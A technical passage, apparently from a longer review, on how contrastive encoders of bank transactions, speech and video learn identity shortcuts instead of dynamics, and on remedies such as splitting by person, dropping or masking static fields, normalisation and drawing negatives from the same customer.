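All these probes can give inflated scores if the same customers appear in both the training and test data. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with four imaginary people. Two are healthy and walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2 metres per second.

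Walking speed predicts the disease poorly in this group, and a classifier tested on people who weren't in its training data would be right about half the time. But if there are ten recordings of each person and the researchers split them at random between training and test sets, the training set will already include recordings of the person who walks at 0.4 metres per second, labelled healthy. The classifier then scores 100% by matching each test recording to a person and repeating that person's label.

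Saeb and colleagues also compared both splits on real phone-sensor data from 30 people doing six activities. When they split by record, the error was about 2%, even with only two people. When they split by person, the error was 27% with two people, 9% with 30, and about 7% when they trained on 29 people and tested on the remaining one. Splitting by record gave lower error because the model had trained on movements from the same people it was tested on. Identity alone couldn't reveal the activity, since everyone did all six.

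A review of 62 papers on predicting clinical outcomes from phones and wearable sensors found that 28 split the data by record. The median error was 5.6% in those papers and 13.0% in the ones that split by person, although the papers studied different problems.

Test scores can be much higher when the same people appear in both the training and test data. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.892 for detecting Parkinson's disease from voice recordings when the data are split by recording, but 0.693 when they are split by person. *DeepArrhythmia* (2026) reports that a classifier found 90.0% of cases of one type of abnormal heartbeat with a random split, but only 9.7% when the training and test patients were different.

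The entity that leaks can be a recording rather than a person. *CoupleFlow* (2026) studies models that use brain recordings to work out which of two speakers someone is listening to. Testing on other parts of the training recordings inflated accuracy by 16.7 to 31.5 points. Testing on new recordings in which people heard the same stories as in training inflated it by at most 2.0 points.

A model tested on new entities can still use other shortcuts that those entities share with the old ones. *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?* (2026) points out that new participants in emotion studies usually watch the same videos as the earlier ones. A model can recognise the video and recall its label, so the paper holds out people and videos together. A bank might hold out both customers and months, since bonuses and tax refunds reach many customers at the same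 time.

Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017), in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, debate how far to follow the advice to split training and test data by person. Little argues that splitting by person doesn't remove confounding. If all the healthy participants are younger than the patients, a classifier can use age and still do well on new people. He suggests testing with both a split by person and a split by record, and treating an unexpected gap between the two scores as a sign that the model may be relying on identity. But a gap can also arise because the model has too few people to learn from. Varoquaux replies that the split should match the intended use, so a model that will follow known patients should be tested on their later records.

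A bank that scores existing customers should test on later months as well as on new customers. Neither split reveals that an encoder is matching birth years, so the reason to separate customers is to make the results of the other tests trustworthy.

### An order for the bank

The bank could run the tests in this order, starting with the cheapest:

1. Before pretraining, set aside some customers and the most recent months. Train the probes for changing variables on one group of customers and test them on another. An identity probe needs the same customers in both parts, but different windows.
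2. Calculate the identity-only floor from real batches and train the static-only model. If both losses are near zero, the contrastive task puts little pressure on the encoder to learn dynamics. If they are high, look for identifiers in the events, such as regular payees.
3. Test whether the full model can find the true continuation among the same customer's windows, with dates and counters removed.
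4. Whatever the retrieval score, probe for a variable that changes within customers and matters to the bank. Compare the result with a probe on the static fields and a network trained directly on the labels. If the direct network does well and the encoder's probe does no better than the static fields, identity is a shortcut for this purpose.
5. If the direct network also fails, the transactions may not contain the signal. If it succeeds, retrain it on shuffled histories to see whether the signal lies in the order of events or only in which events occurred.
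6. Use edited pairs of histories to find out which changes the encoder misses. Probe for identity last, mainly to measure what a later remedy removes.

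## Removing identifying fields from the input

If an encoder picks the right continuation by matching birth years and branches, the simplest remedy is to leave those fields out of its input. Butvinik and colleagues did this with their fraud-detection model.

### The Temporal Contrastive Transformer

Researchers at NICE Actimize, which sells software for detecting financial crime, trained the Temporal Contrastive Transformer on several years of wire transfers and electronic payments made by businesses. The model applies contrastive predictive coding (CPC) with two recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running summary. The first network summarises a short window of transactions in 32 numbers, and the second reads these summaries in order to build the context. Each anchor has 256 negatives drawn at random from the same batch, nearly all of which will belong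 to other businesses.

The design borrows from a forecasting model that has separate inputs for static and changing attributes, so it could easily have included the static fields. In preliminary experiments, however, feeding these fields into the encoder let the model tell positives from negatives without relying on how the transactions changed over time. Butvinik and colleagues therefore removed the fields and pretrained on the transactions alone.

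They then froze the encoder and trained XGBoost, a standard classifier built from decision trees, to detect fraud. For comparison, they gave it 30 expert-designed features, such as how recently a business had made a payment and whether it was using a new device.

| Input to the classifier | Training AUC | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 30 engineered features | 0.977 | 0.9245 |
| Embeddings | 0.984 | 0.8644 |
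| Both | 0.992 | 0.9205 |

The embeddings clearly carry information about fraud, but less than the engineered features. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the classifier caught about 80% of the fraud using the features and about 69% using the embeddings. Combining the two didn't help, but the difference of 0.004 comes from a single split of the data, so it isn't evidence that the embeddings did harm. Butvinik and colleagues conclude that the embeddings largely repeat what the features already capture, and that the method is not ready for production.

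The paper reports the shortcut but gives no figures for the version with static fields and no identity probe for either version, so readers can't tell how much dropping the fields helped. The AUC of 0.8644 doesn't show this either, because stable habits can also predict fraud if it is more common in some kinds of business than in others.

### Habits as identifiers

Even without the identifying fields, the negatives still come from other customers, so the model can still lower the loss by using anything in the transactions that identifies the customer.

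The earlier split of a window into static attributes $C$ and activity $F$ shows what changes. Let $C$ now stand for everything constant about a customer, including habits. With the fields in the input, identity contributed $H(C)$ to the information shared by anchor and positive. Without them, the windows contain only activity, and the chain rule gives

$$I(F; F^+) \;\le\; I(C; F^+) + I(F; F^+ \mid C)$$

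The first term, which replaces $H(C)$, measures how much a window of activity reveals about which customer produced it. The second term still measures dynamics. If a week of payments always identified the customer, the first term would equal $H(C)$, and removing the identifying fields would achieve nothing.

A model could solve most of the task even if customers had much weaker habits. Suppose that customers fall into 1,000 equally common groups, that they never change group, and that any week of a customer's payments reveals their group. With 256 candidates, a model that used only the group could reach a loss of 0.17, the same as with three static fields of ten values each.

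In three months of card records for 1.1 million people, the shop and day of four purchases were enough to single out 90% of them. Even when the records gave only a 15-day period, a cluster of 350 shops and a rough price for each purchase, ten purchases identified more than 80% of people, though four identified fewer than 15%.

Finding a person from four known purchases is easier than the contrastive task, though, because those purchases are in the records being searched. An encoder has to match one period's payments with different payments from a later period, which it can do only from habits that persist and differ between customers.

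Surkov and colleagues provide evidence that habits persist. In three sets of bank transactions, their similarity scores for windows of the same history averaged between 0.73 and 0.84, where 1 means identical, and most customers' histories drifted very little. This doesn't show that the habits differ enough to identify anyone. If all customers divided their spending between groceries and fuel in the same way, a stable mix wouldn't help identify any of them.

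The payments model at Ant International shows that an easy cue in the activity can do a lot of damage. Han and colleagues trained an encoder to match the older part of a history with a summary of what followed. The summary contained 24 statistics about amounts, timing and how often attributes such as the card changed, so the encoder could not match on birth year or branch. But the random candidate futures varied widely in activity, and a future with three transactions is easy to distinguish from one with 300.

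After fine-tuning on 10% of the labels, the encoder trained with random candidates caught 5.64% of the risky transactions when the bank could intervene in 0.5% of traffic. An encoder trained with similarly active candidates caught 24.62%. With similarly active candidates, even an encoder trained to match each history with somebody else's future caught 14.62%. These differences are large, but Han and colleagues pretrained each version only once and didn't probe which cues the encoders used, so the explanation remains an inference.

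### An embedding map ordered by age

Butvinik and colleagues plotted their embeddings with UMAP, which maps long vectors to points on a plane and tries to keep similar vectors close together. They sized each point by the customer's age. Customers of similar age formed regions that merged gradually into one another, although age was not used in training. They take this as a sign that the model has captured the temporal dynamics of behaviour.

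But the map could be explained at least as well by an encoder that recognises customers by their habits. Suppose older customers spend more at pharmacies and less on games. An encoder that matched windows by these preferences would put customers with similar preferences close together, so the map would be ordered by age even if the encoder had learned nothing about how anyone's spending changes.

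Results on a public set of card transactions support this second reading. *EBES* trained a recurrent network to predict customers' age groups. Accuracy fell by only 0.44% without timestamps, and it was 0.62% higher than on the original data when the events were also shuffled. In those transactions, age evidently shows in what people buy rather than in the order of their purchases.

*EBES* also found that CoLES pretraining raised accuracy on age group from 0.626 to 0.634 over the same type of network without pretraining. CoLES did not improve predictions of future purchases in a larger banking dataset, where the AUC was 0.826 with it and 0.827 without it. *EBES* attributes this to the way CoLES treats all slices of a history as members of one class.

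The meaning of "age" in the map is unclear. Butvinik and colleagues describe their data as businesses' payments and never define customer age. If age means how long a business has held its account, the ordering might simply reflect that older accounts are busier.

Another result suggests that the encoder does register change. Embeddings of fraudulent activity differed more from those of the surrounding windows than embeddings of legitimate activity did. An encoder that represented only identity would give all of a customer's windows nearly the same vector. However, even an untrained network gives unusual payments unusual vectors, so the bank would need to compare the pretrained encoder with an untrained one to see what pretraining added.

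### Replacing card and device numbers with local labels

Some of the strongest identifiers, such as card, device and account numbers, are part of the transactions themselves. Dropping them loses useful information, because a sudden switch to a new device can be a sign that someone has taken over the account.

*ID2Pattern* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) removes card numbers but keeps the pattern of card use. It labels each card by the order in which it first appears in a customer's history, so cards 4471, 4471, 9032 and 4471 become 1, 1, 2 and 1. Two customers who switch cards in the same way therefore get the same labels. Three further values record whether the card is new, how often it has appeared so far and how many events have passed since its last use. The method encodes devices and accounts in the same way.

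The test used more than 100 million payment sequences. The table shows recall among the 1% of transactions with the highest risk scores, relative to that of a model given no card, device or account numbers.

| Treatment of the numbers | Change in recall |
|---|---|
| Hashed numbers as input | −11.9% |
| Local labels | +7.0% |
| Local labels plus pretrained patterns | +22.6% |

The model performed worse with hashed numbers than with the fields left out. When Zhao and colleagues replaced all the numbers in the test data with new ones, the hashed-number model's recall fell to 50.5% below the baseline, so it had learned to rely on particular cards and devices. The replacement did not affect the model with local labels, because those labels depend only on which events share a number.

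These are supervised fraud models, and the one in the last row was pretrained to fill in hidden labels, so the results don't show how local labels would affect a contrastive model. For CPC, the bank would have to restart the numbering in every window. Otherwise a customer already on a fifth card would still be using card 5 in the next window, which could reveal the match. But restarting the numbering hides whether the card used in June is the one used in May, information a fraud model needs. The bank could restart it for pretraining and give the fraud classifier labels that run through the whole history.

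### Normalising each customer's level and scale

How much a customer usually spends also helps to identify them. The bank can remove this cue by subtracting the customer's average $\mu_i$ from each amount and dividing by the customer's standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

$$\tilde{x}_{i,t} = \frac{x_{i,t} - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Suppose one customer's payments average €40 with a standard deviation of €10, and another's average €400 with a standard deviation of €100. Standardizing each customer's amounts separately turns a €50 payment by the first and a €500 payment by the second into the same value, 1, so the typical amount no longer distinguishes the two customers. The timing of their payments and the kinds of shop they use might still distinguish them.

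If the bank calculates the average used for normalisation over the anchor and the positive together, and both contain the same number of payments, their normalised averages always add up to zero. The model could then pick the positive by finding the candidate whose average is the exact opposite of the anchor's. Normalising each window separately avoids this, but it also hides any rise or fall in spending between the windows.

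It is probably better to normalise each candidate by its own customer's earlier payments, which keeps such changes visible. *Time Series as Language* (2026) uses a similar rule for general time series. It computes the average and scale from at most the first 128 values, so later values don't change how earlier ones appear.

*Be Wary of Your Time Series Preprocessing* (2026) compares normalising each series by its own statistics with normalising all series by shared statistics. The table shows the accuracy of one of the paper's models on four public datasets.

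| What the model has to identify | Own statistics | Shared statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Which of nine speakers is saying a Japanese vowel | 79.8% | 97.8% |
| Which Arabic digit someone is saying | 98.3% | 98.4% |
| Whether a heart sound is normal | 73.0% | 77.2% |
| The day of the week, from road traffic | 88.1% | 85.4% |

Normalising each series separately removed some information about the speaker and barely affected information about the spoken digits, which is what the bank would want. Two other models gave the same pattern on both speech tasks. But speaker identification was still 79.8% accurate, far above the 11% expected from guessing among nine speakers, which means much of the information about identity lies in something other than level and scale. Normalisation can also remove useful information, as with the heart sounds, where the level seems to help with the diagnosis.

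*Time Series as Language* makes the same distinction between tasks. A forecasting model can discard level and scale, but classification often depends on them, so the model stores both as extra tokens next to the normalised series. *NuTime* (2023) and *UTICA* (2026) also encode averages and standard deviations separately from the normalised values. In a contrastive model that compares customers, supplying these values during pretraining would restore the shortcut, so the bank should supply them only to the classifier.

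### Removing identity after training

A speech recording has no speaker field to remove, but speakers can be identified almost perfectly from CPC's representations. Several groups have therefore tried to remove speaker information from the representations after training.

van Niekerk, Nortje and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Speaker Information in Self-Supervised Models to Improve Zero-Resource Speech Processing*, started from the fact that a voice stays the same throughout an utterance while the phones keep changing. Averaging CPC's vectors over the utterance should blur the phones and preserve the voice. Comparing these averages was indeed enough to name the right speaker, out of 40, for 95.8% of utterances. The researchers then subtracted the average from every vector in the utterance and divided by the standard deviation.

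*Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces* removes the directions in which speakers differ. The method averages all of each speaker's vectors and finds the directions along which these averages vary most. For each such direction $v$, of length 1, it replaces a vector $z$ with

$$z' = z - (z^{\top} v)\,v$$

which has no component along $v$. Both papers used the same large CPC model and probed for 40 speakers, so a guess would be right 2.5% of the time.

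| Removal method | Probe | Speaker accuracy | Phone accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardising each utterance | linear | 93.4% → 14.8% | 75.7% → 77.0% |
| Standardising each utterance | one hidden layer | 99.5% → 89.0% | 80.1% → 79.7% |
| Removing directions found on the same speakers | linear | 99.6% → 17.7% | 74.8% → 74.6% |
| Removing directions found on 251 other speakers | linear | 99.6% → 34.5% | not reported |

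Standardising the vectors keeps linear probes from recovering most of the speaker information and barely affects phone information. But after van Niekerk and colleagues did this, a probe with one hidden layer still identified the speaker 89% of the time, so most of the information remained in a less accessible form. Directions learned from one group of speakers also worked less well on another.

A newer speech model also kept some speaker information after an attempt to remove it. *Eta-WavLM* (Ruggiero, Testa and colleagues, 2025) used a separate speaker-recognition model to predict the part of each representation that depends on the voice, then subtracted it. Accuracy at telling ten speakers apart fell from 82.3% to 55.7%, still well above the 10% expected by chance.

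Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, compared five ways of finding speaker directions in HuBERT, a speech model that learns by filling in hidden stretches of sound. The best method, LEACE, is guaranteed to leave no speaker information that a linear probe can use in the data it was fitted to. The guarantee did not hold for new speakers, and fitting LEACE to 1,172 speakers instead of 40 helped only slightly. Removing more directions removed more speaker information, but Naowarat and colleagues conclude that removing all of it would damage phone recognition. A similar method fitted to a bank's current customers would probably work less well on new ones.

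Removal after training also can't supply dynamics that the encoder never learned. Phone accuracy hardly changed in either CPC experiment, so removing speaker information didn't reveal much new information about phones. It did make distances between vectors depend more on phones. Removing speaker directions lowered the ABX error across speakers from 4.11% to 3.77%. This CPC model had also been trained with negatives from the same speaker, which encouraged it to learn phones. If an encoder has learned little besides identity, removing identity will leave little. Adversarial training tries to remove identity while the encoder is still learning.

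The bank could still use the speech researchers' trick by subtracting a customer's average vector from the vector for each week. The remainder describes how that week differs from the customer's usual behaviour. Keeping the average as a separate input would give a fraud model information about both the usual behaviour and the change. New customers are a problem because the bank has no reliable average for them yet.

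### Adding the fields back

Static fields are often useful for the final prediction. Giving four profile fields directly to the probe improved Burakov's predictions of product purchases, for example, and *INTENT* (2026) notes that payment models commonly join a customer's profile to the event sequence. A bank that drops the fields for pretraining can still use them afterwards:

1. Pretrain the encoder on transactions alone.
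2. Freeze it and compute an embedding for each customer.
3. Append the customer's branch, birth year and other static fields to the embedding.
4. Train the fraud classifier on the combined list.

This avoids the shortcut because the classifier learns from fraud labels. Recognising a customer no longer reduces the loss by itself, so the classifier will use the branch only to the extent that it helps predict fraud. It may still learn a spurious link between a branch and fraud, as the pneumonia model did with hospitals, so the bank should test it on branches absent from the training data.

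Butvinik and colleagues didn't try this. Their combined model added the 30 engineered features, which describe behaviour, so its AUC of 0.9205 doesn't show what the static fields would contribute.

Han and colleagues chose candidates with similar activity, which weakened the training signal for representing how active a customer was. Activity still helps to predict risk, so they added a second training task in which the encoder had to predict activity statistics directly. Without this task, recall fell from 24.62% to 15.10%, again with one pretraining run for each version. The extra task trains the encoder to represent activity without making activity any more useful for picking the right candidate.

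Adding the fields only at the end also has a drawback. For example, regular large cash deposits are normal for a restaurant but suspicious for a consultancy. An encoder without these fields has to compress both histories in the same way, and it may discard a detail that matters only for the consultancy and that the classifier can't recover later.

Butvinik and colleagues suggest, as future work, letting static fields influence which inputs the encoder attends to without entering the representations that the loss compares. CPC offers one way to do this, since it treats the past and the candidates differently. The bank could give the fields only to the network that reads the past, not to the one that encodes the candidates. The model would then have no branch code to match. At most, it could learn what customers of that branch typically do next, so identity would contribute $I(C; F^+)$ rather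 than $H(C)$. If the fields also influenced how the encoder reads the candidates, the candidates' representations could contain traces of them that the model could use to match customers.

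## Augmentations that change what two views share

The bank can also keep an identifying field but change it in one of the two windows that the model has to match. If the anchor shows a customer's real branch and every candidate shows a branch drawn at random, comparing branches no longer helps the model find the positive. The same is true of any other cue that the bank alters independently in the two windows. Most research on such alterations, called augmentations, comes from images and video, where the identifying cue is mixed in with everything else and there is no column to delete.

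### Colour histograms

SimCLR makes its positive pairs by cropping a photograph twice. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced the method in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* and noticed that two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours. A histogram of pixel intensities was enough to tell their example images apart. They conjecture that a network can match crops by their histograms and learn little about what the photograph shows. SimCLR therefore also randomly changes the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of each crop.

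Strengthening this colour distortion from one eighth of the default to the full default raised a linear probe's accuracy on ImageNet from 59.6% to 63.2%. The same change lowered a supervised network's accuracy from 77.0% to 75.7%. A supervised network never has to match crops, so this difference fits the conjecture, although it doesn't show directly that the encoders used histograms.

Changing the colours is not enough by itself. *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) quotes SimCLR's accuracy as 56.3% with cropping and colour distortion, but 18.8% with colour distortion alone. Without cropping, both copies have the same layout, so the model can presumably match them by layout alone. The random bits in the RandBit experiments did so much damage for a similar reason, since no augmentation changed them.

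### How much two views should share

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, propose a rule for how far to go. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the two views of an input $x$, and let $y$ be what the finished model has to predict. The best views minimise $I(v_1; v_2)$ subject to

$$I(v_1; y) = I(v_2; y) = I(x; y)$$

so each view keeps everything that matters for the task, and the two have as little else in common as possible. If they share more than this, the encoder learns irrelevant features. If they share less, it loses relevant ones. When Tian and colleagues took pairs of patches from a photograph at increasing distances, accuracy first rose and then fell, with the best results at an offset of 128 pixels.

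They also built a toy video dataset that resembles the bank's problem. In each video, a handwritten digit moves across a background photograph. The digit and the background stay the same throughout, so both are static identifiers, and only the digit's position changes. The anchor is a series of frames, and the positive is a single later frame. The researchers could randomize the background, the digit, or its position in the positive, and they used linear probes to test what the encoder had learned.

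| What anchor and positive share | Digit (error) | Background (error) | Position (error in pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background, digit and position | 88.8% | 56.3% | 16.2 |
| Digit and position | 14.5% | 88.9% | 13.7 |
| Position only | 57.9% | 87.6% | 3.95 |
| Supervised network, for comparison | 3.4% | 45.3% | 0.93 |

When the two views shared the digit, its position and the background, the encoder learned the background and almost nothing about the digit. Its error in classifying the digit was close to the 90% expected from guessing among ten digits. When the background was replaced in one view, the encoder learned the digit but still little about its position, because it now relied on the digit as the static identifier. It learned where the digit was going only when the digit changed as well. Similarly, if a bank scrambles only the branch identifiers in its data, the encoder could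 still recognise customers by their spending habits and fail to detect a growing debt.

### Video backgrounds

In contrastive training on real video, the positive is usually another clip from the same video and the negatives come from other videos. The background then corresponds to the customer's static fields. Two clips of a diver share the pool and the springboard, but the diver may be standing still in one and taking off in the other.

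Ding, Qian and Xiong (2022), in *Dual Contrastive Learning for Spatio-temporal Representation*, tested how much contrastive pretraining on video depends on motion. They replaced the second clip in each positive pair with one of its frames, repeated 16 times, and pretrained an encoder to match full clips to these stills. A linear probe on UCF101, a set of about 13,000 clips of 101 human actions, reached 48.1% accuracy, compared with 48.9% when both clips were moving. The motion in the second clip therefore added only 0.8 percentage points.

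#### Adding a still frame

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Removing the Background by Adding the Background*, alter one of the two clips as follows:

1. Pick one frame $x^{(k)}$ of the clip at random.
2. Draw a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 0.3.
3. Blend the chosen frame into every frame $x^{(j)}$ of the clip:

$$\hat{x}^{(j)} = (1-\lambda)\,x^{(j)} + \lambda\,x^{(k)}$$

4. Train the encoder to match the result to the unaltered clip.

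The added frame is the same throughout, so it cancels when we subtract one frame from the next. The differences between frames are only multiplied by $1-\lambda$, which preserves the motion.

It is less clear that adding a frame from the same video removes the background cue. If the camera doesn't move, the added frame has the same background as the others, so blending it in changes only the area around the moving person. Wang and colleagues argue that an encoder that learns to ignore the added frame also learns to ignore the background they share. But if the method works by breaking the match between the two views' backgrounds, a frame from a different video should work better, and in their experiments it worked worse.

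#### Replacing the background

Ding, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Motion-aware Contrastive Video Representation Learning via Foreground-background Merging*, replace the background outright:

1. For each pixel, add up the changes in colour from frame to frame. The sum is large mainly at the edges of moving objects.
2. Count the colours in the half of the image that changes most and in the tenth that changes least. A colour that is common in the first and rare in the second probably belongs to the moving object.
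3. Keep the pixels most likely to be foreground, for example the top half.
4. Fill the rest of the image from a clip of another video in the batch.
5. Use the composite and a second clip from the original video as the positive pair.

The filling has to contain some movement of its own. Ding, Li and colleagues warn that if the filling were always still, the model could learn to detect which region moves, so the augmentation would introduce a new shortcut.

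Both groups compared material from the same video with material from other videos. They used the same type of network, pretrained it on UCF101 and fine-tuned it on the action labels.

| Source of the added frame or background | Adding a still frame | Replacing the background |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.7% | 75.8% |
| Same video | 82.4% | 77.4% |
| Another video | 77.4% | 81.2% |

Replacing the background helped more when the new background came from another video, but blending in a frame helped more when the frame came from the same video. The first result fits the principle, since a background from the same video still matches. Blending in a frame from another video may have helped less because it leaves at least 70% of the original background visible. But that doesn't explain why a frame from the same video helped so much, and that gain may have little to do with matching.

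UCF101 is a weak test because many of its actions are recognisable from the scene. Diving48 is a better one because its 48 kinds of dive take place in similar surroundings. Pretraining on a larger video collection gave 72.9% accuracy on Diving48 with background replacement and 62.4% with an added still frame, compared with 57.4% without pretraining.

#### Separating static from dynamic input

Ding, Qian and Xiong train the representation of a full clip to match those of two reduced versions of another clip from the same video, without trying to hide the background. One version repeats a single frame, so it contains no motion, and the other consists of the differences between successive frames, which contain almost no background.

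| What the full clip has to match | Probe accuracy on UCF101 |
|---|---|
| Another full clip | 48.9% |
| A repeated frame | 48.1% |
| Frame differences | 55.2% |
| A repeated frame and frame differences | 60.2% |

Matching both the background and the motion worked better than matching either alone, so the background was useful once it stopped displacing the motion. This makes the approach attractive for fraud detection, which needs both a customer's habits and changes in them. A bank could train the representation of a window of transactions to match a summary of the customer's usual spending and, separately, the week-to-week changes in spending.

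However, two clips of one video often show different movements, so their frame differences may not make a good positive pair. The dual contrastive method searches other videos for clips with similar motion and uses those as positives, which raised accuracy from 64.3% to 67.1% in its full version. A bank would face the same mismatch, because a customer's spending may rise one month and fall the next.

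### Shortcuts in temporal tasks

Some video researchers add tasks that depend on time, such as detecting shuffled frames. These tasks have shortcuts too. Dave, Jenni and Shah (2023), in *No More Shortcuts*, used two of them:

- **Finding misplaced frames.** The researchers replace up to half of the frames in a sequence with frames from other moments of the video, and the model marks which ones don't belong.
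- **Predicting the skip rate.** The sequence jumps ahead by 1, 4 or 8 frames at each step, and the model predicts the size of each jump.

To test whether these tasks require an understanding of the whole scene, the researchers trained models on small patches, 32 pixels wide instead of 224. On misplaced frames, the patch model came close to the full-frame model, with a mean average precision of 78.2% compared with 87.6%. They then cropped every frame independently, so that the same position in the image no longer showed the same part of the scene across frames. The patch model fell to 26.1%, while the full-frame model still reached 84.1%. This is unusually direct evidence that an augmentation removed a shortcut and left the intended solution available.

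The full method scored 4 to 7 points higher than contrastive training alone on action recognition and video retrieval. Most of the gain came from the temporal tasks. Without independent cropping, scores dropped by 2 to 4 points but stayed above the contrastive baseline.

### Static bias in 2025 and 2026

These methods are several years old, and newer models still favor appearance. *SemanticMoments* (Huberman, Goldberg et al., 2026) tested video encoders on only 40 clips. For each clip, the encoder had to place nearest the one candidate out of 1,000 that showed the same movement in a different setting. VideoMoCo, a contrastive model, succeeded on 5 clips (12.5%), no better than DINOv2, an image model that sees one frame at a time. V-JEPA 2, which learns by predicting the representations of hidden parts of a video, succeeded on 11 (27.5%).

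V-JEPA 2 has nevertheless learned a good deal about motion. According to *World Models* (2026), it reaches 77.3% on Something-Something v2, a test of motion understanding. As with timing in the paired waveforms, a trained classifier can use the motion information even if appearance dominates the distances between vectors.

Huberman and colleagues raised DINOv2's score to 42.5% without any training. They computed the variance and skewness of each image patch's features over time, as well as the average, to capture how the features change. The 42.5% is probably optimistic because it was the best of several weightings tried on the same 40 clips, and equal weights gave 30%. A bank that averages a customer's weekly vectors could also add these statistics, which take little compute.

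Larger models that combine video and language also rely on backgrounds. In *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025) tested models on clips that show a person performing one action in a setting typical of another. Given five answer choices, InternVL3-78B chose the person's action 45.7% of the time and the action suggested by the background 48.4%. *Fovea-JEPA* (2026) notes that such models also remain weakly sensitive to whether a video is played backwards.

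### Masking and swapping a customer's static fields

Static fields are easier to alter in a bank's data than in video, because they have their own columns and need no segmentation. Suppose these fields together identify each of a million customers. The bank leaves the anchor unchanged and alters the fields in some share of the 256 candidate windows. It can mask them with a blank marker or swap in the values of another customer chosen at random. The table gives the lowest loss a model can reach by comparing fields.

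| Share of candidates altered | Masked | Swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 2.43 | 2.77 |
| 90% | 4.90 | 4.99 |
| 100% | 5.55 | 5.55 |

At 50%, half of the anchors still have a positive with its real fields, which the model identifies immediately. For the other half, masking narrows the choice to about 128 blank candidates, while swapping leaves all 256 because a swapped candidate looks like any other customer. This gap narrows if the model can detect the candidates the bank has altered because their fields clash with the payments.

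The bank has to treat positives and negatives alike. If it masked only the positives, the blank marker itself would identify the right answer.

The augmentation also has to alter all the identifying fields. In the earlier four-field example, masking one field in every candidate still leaves a floor of only 0.17.

Swapping every candidate's fields changes the shared information in the same way as giving the fields only to the network that reads the past. In both cases, identity contributes $I(C; F^+)$ instead of $H(C)$. Altering half of the candidates is a compromise, since representing identity still lowers the encoder's loss, but learning dynamics can also lower it substantially.

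These figures are calculations about the loss, and a trained encoder might still fail to find the dynamics. But in the moving-digit experiment, which tested a close analogue, replacing the background in one view changed what the encoder learned.

### What augmentation cannot fix

Choosing an augmentation that alters the cue requires knowing what the cue is. Tian and colleagues tried to automate this choice by training a network to recolour images so that two sets of colour channels shared as little information as possible. The network usually removed too much shared information, and results varied widely between runs. Using 5,000 labelled images to make each view keep what the task needed raised accuracy from 82.4% to 86.0%. A bank with a few hundred confirmed frauds may not have enough labels for this.

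Habits are harder than fields to alter without losing useful information. The bank could multiply all the amounts in one window by a random factor, so that a customer's usual spending level no longer matched between windows, but then a real doubling of spending would look like another random factor. Shifting the times of payments would hide a regular payday, but it would also hide a late salary. By the content-and-style theorem, an encoder that compares two views directly tends to discard whatever varies at random between them, even if the bank needs it.

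When Wang and colleagues blended two videos frame by frame, which garbles the motion, accuracy fell from 72.7% to 68.3%, lower than with no such augmentation. In the waveform experiment by Yang and colleagues, an encoder trained to match crops to full windows could not represent when an event happened.

An augmentation that removes the intended cue can still lower accuracy where that cue was informative. Zhou and colleagues trained action classifiers on extra videos with swapped backgrounds. Their baseline network then mistook the background's action for the person's in 14.4% of mismatched clips, down from 23.4%, but its accuracy on ordinary videos fell from 49.9% to 46.6%. A network that combined the full video with a cut-out of the person fell from 52.2% to 39.7% on ordinary videos. These were supervised models, so the background had been helping them with the task they were tested on,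 as a customer's age or occupation might help a bank predict default.

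## Drawing negatives from the same entity

The bank can change the negatives instead of altering the windows. If all 256 candidates come from one customer's history, they share that customer's branch, birth year and stable habits, along with any identifying trait nobody at the bank has noticed.

### Why identity stops helping

The InfoNCE loss depends only on differences between candidates' scores. Suppose a candidate gets 10 points for coming from the anchor's customer and up to 2 points for following plausibly from the anchor's payments. If the negatives come from other customers, the 10 points are enough to separate the positive from them, and the 2 points barely affect the loss. Every candidate gets the 10 points when the negatives are other weeks of the same customer, so those points cancel out and only the 2 points can distinguish the positive.

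All 255 negatives now share the anchor's identity, so the lowest loss the model can reach from identity alone rises to log 256, or 5.55, which is chance level. The optimal score then depends only on how much likelier a candidate's activity is after this anchor than for this customer in general. A week full of pharmacy purchases no longer scores well just because the customer often shops at pharmacies.

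### The conditional objective

Ziarko and colleagues turn this into a training objective. They first draw a value of $C$, then a positive pair $(X, X^+)$ with that value, and then negatives with the same value. The loss is ordinary InfoNCE, but the bound now concerns a different quantity:

$$I(X; X^+ \mid C) \;\ge\; \log N - \mathcal{L}_N$$

To see how this relates to what standard training maximises, we can expand the information that $X$ and $C$ together give about $X^+$ in two ways:

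$$I(X^+; X, C) = I(X^+; C) + I(X^+; X \mid C)$$

$$I(X^+; X, C) = I(X^+; X) + I(X^+; C \mid X)$$

The left sides are equal, so the right sides are too, and

$$I(X; X^+ \mid C) = I(X; X^+) + I(X^+; C \mid X) - I(X^+; C)$$

If $X^+$ is independent of $C$ given $X$, the middle term is zero. This holds whenever the anchor shows $C$ in full, as it does when every window includes the customer's branch and birth year, because someone who has seen the anchor learns nothing new from being told $C$. What remains is

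$$I(X; X^+ \mid C) = I(X; X^+) - I(X^+; C)$$

In the earlier example with a million customers, the future window revealed 20 bits about a customer's identity and 2 bits about dynamics. Standard training can use all 22 bits. The conditional objective subtracts the 20 identity bits and leaves the 2 bits the bank wants. Adversarial training tries to remove the same identity term, but it needs a second network to do so, while drawing negatives from the same entity does not.

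The independence assumption fails if the anchor reveals only part of $C$. Suppose the bank has removed the static fields and $C$ stands for habits. An anchor from a customer's holiday reveals little about normal spending, so knowing who the customer is would still help predict the following week. The middle term is then positive, and the conditional information is larger than the difference. The cancellation doesn't depend on the assumption, because the negatives still share the customer's habits.

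### Speech: small gains and a large one

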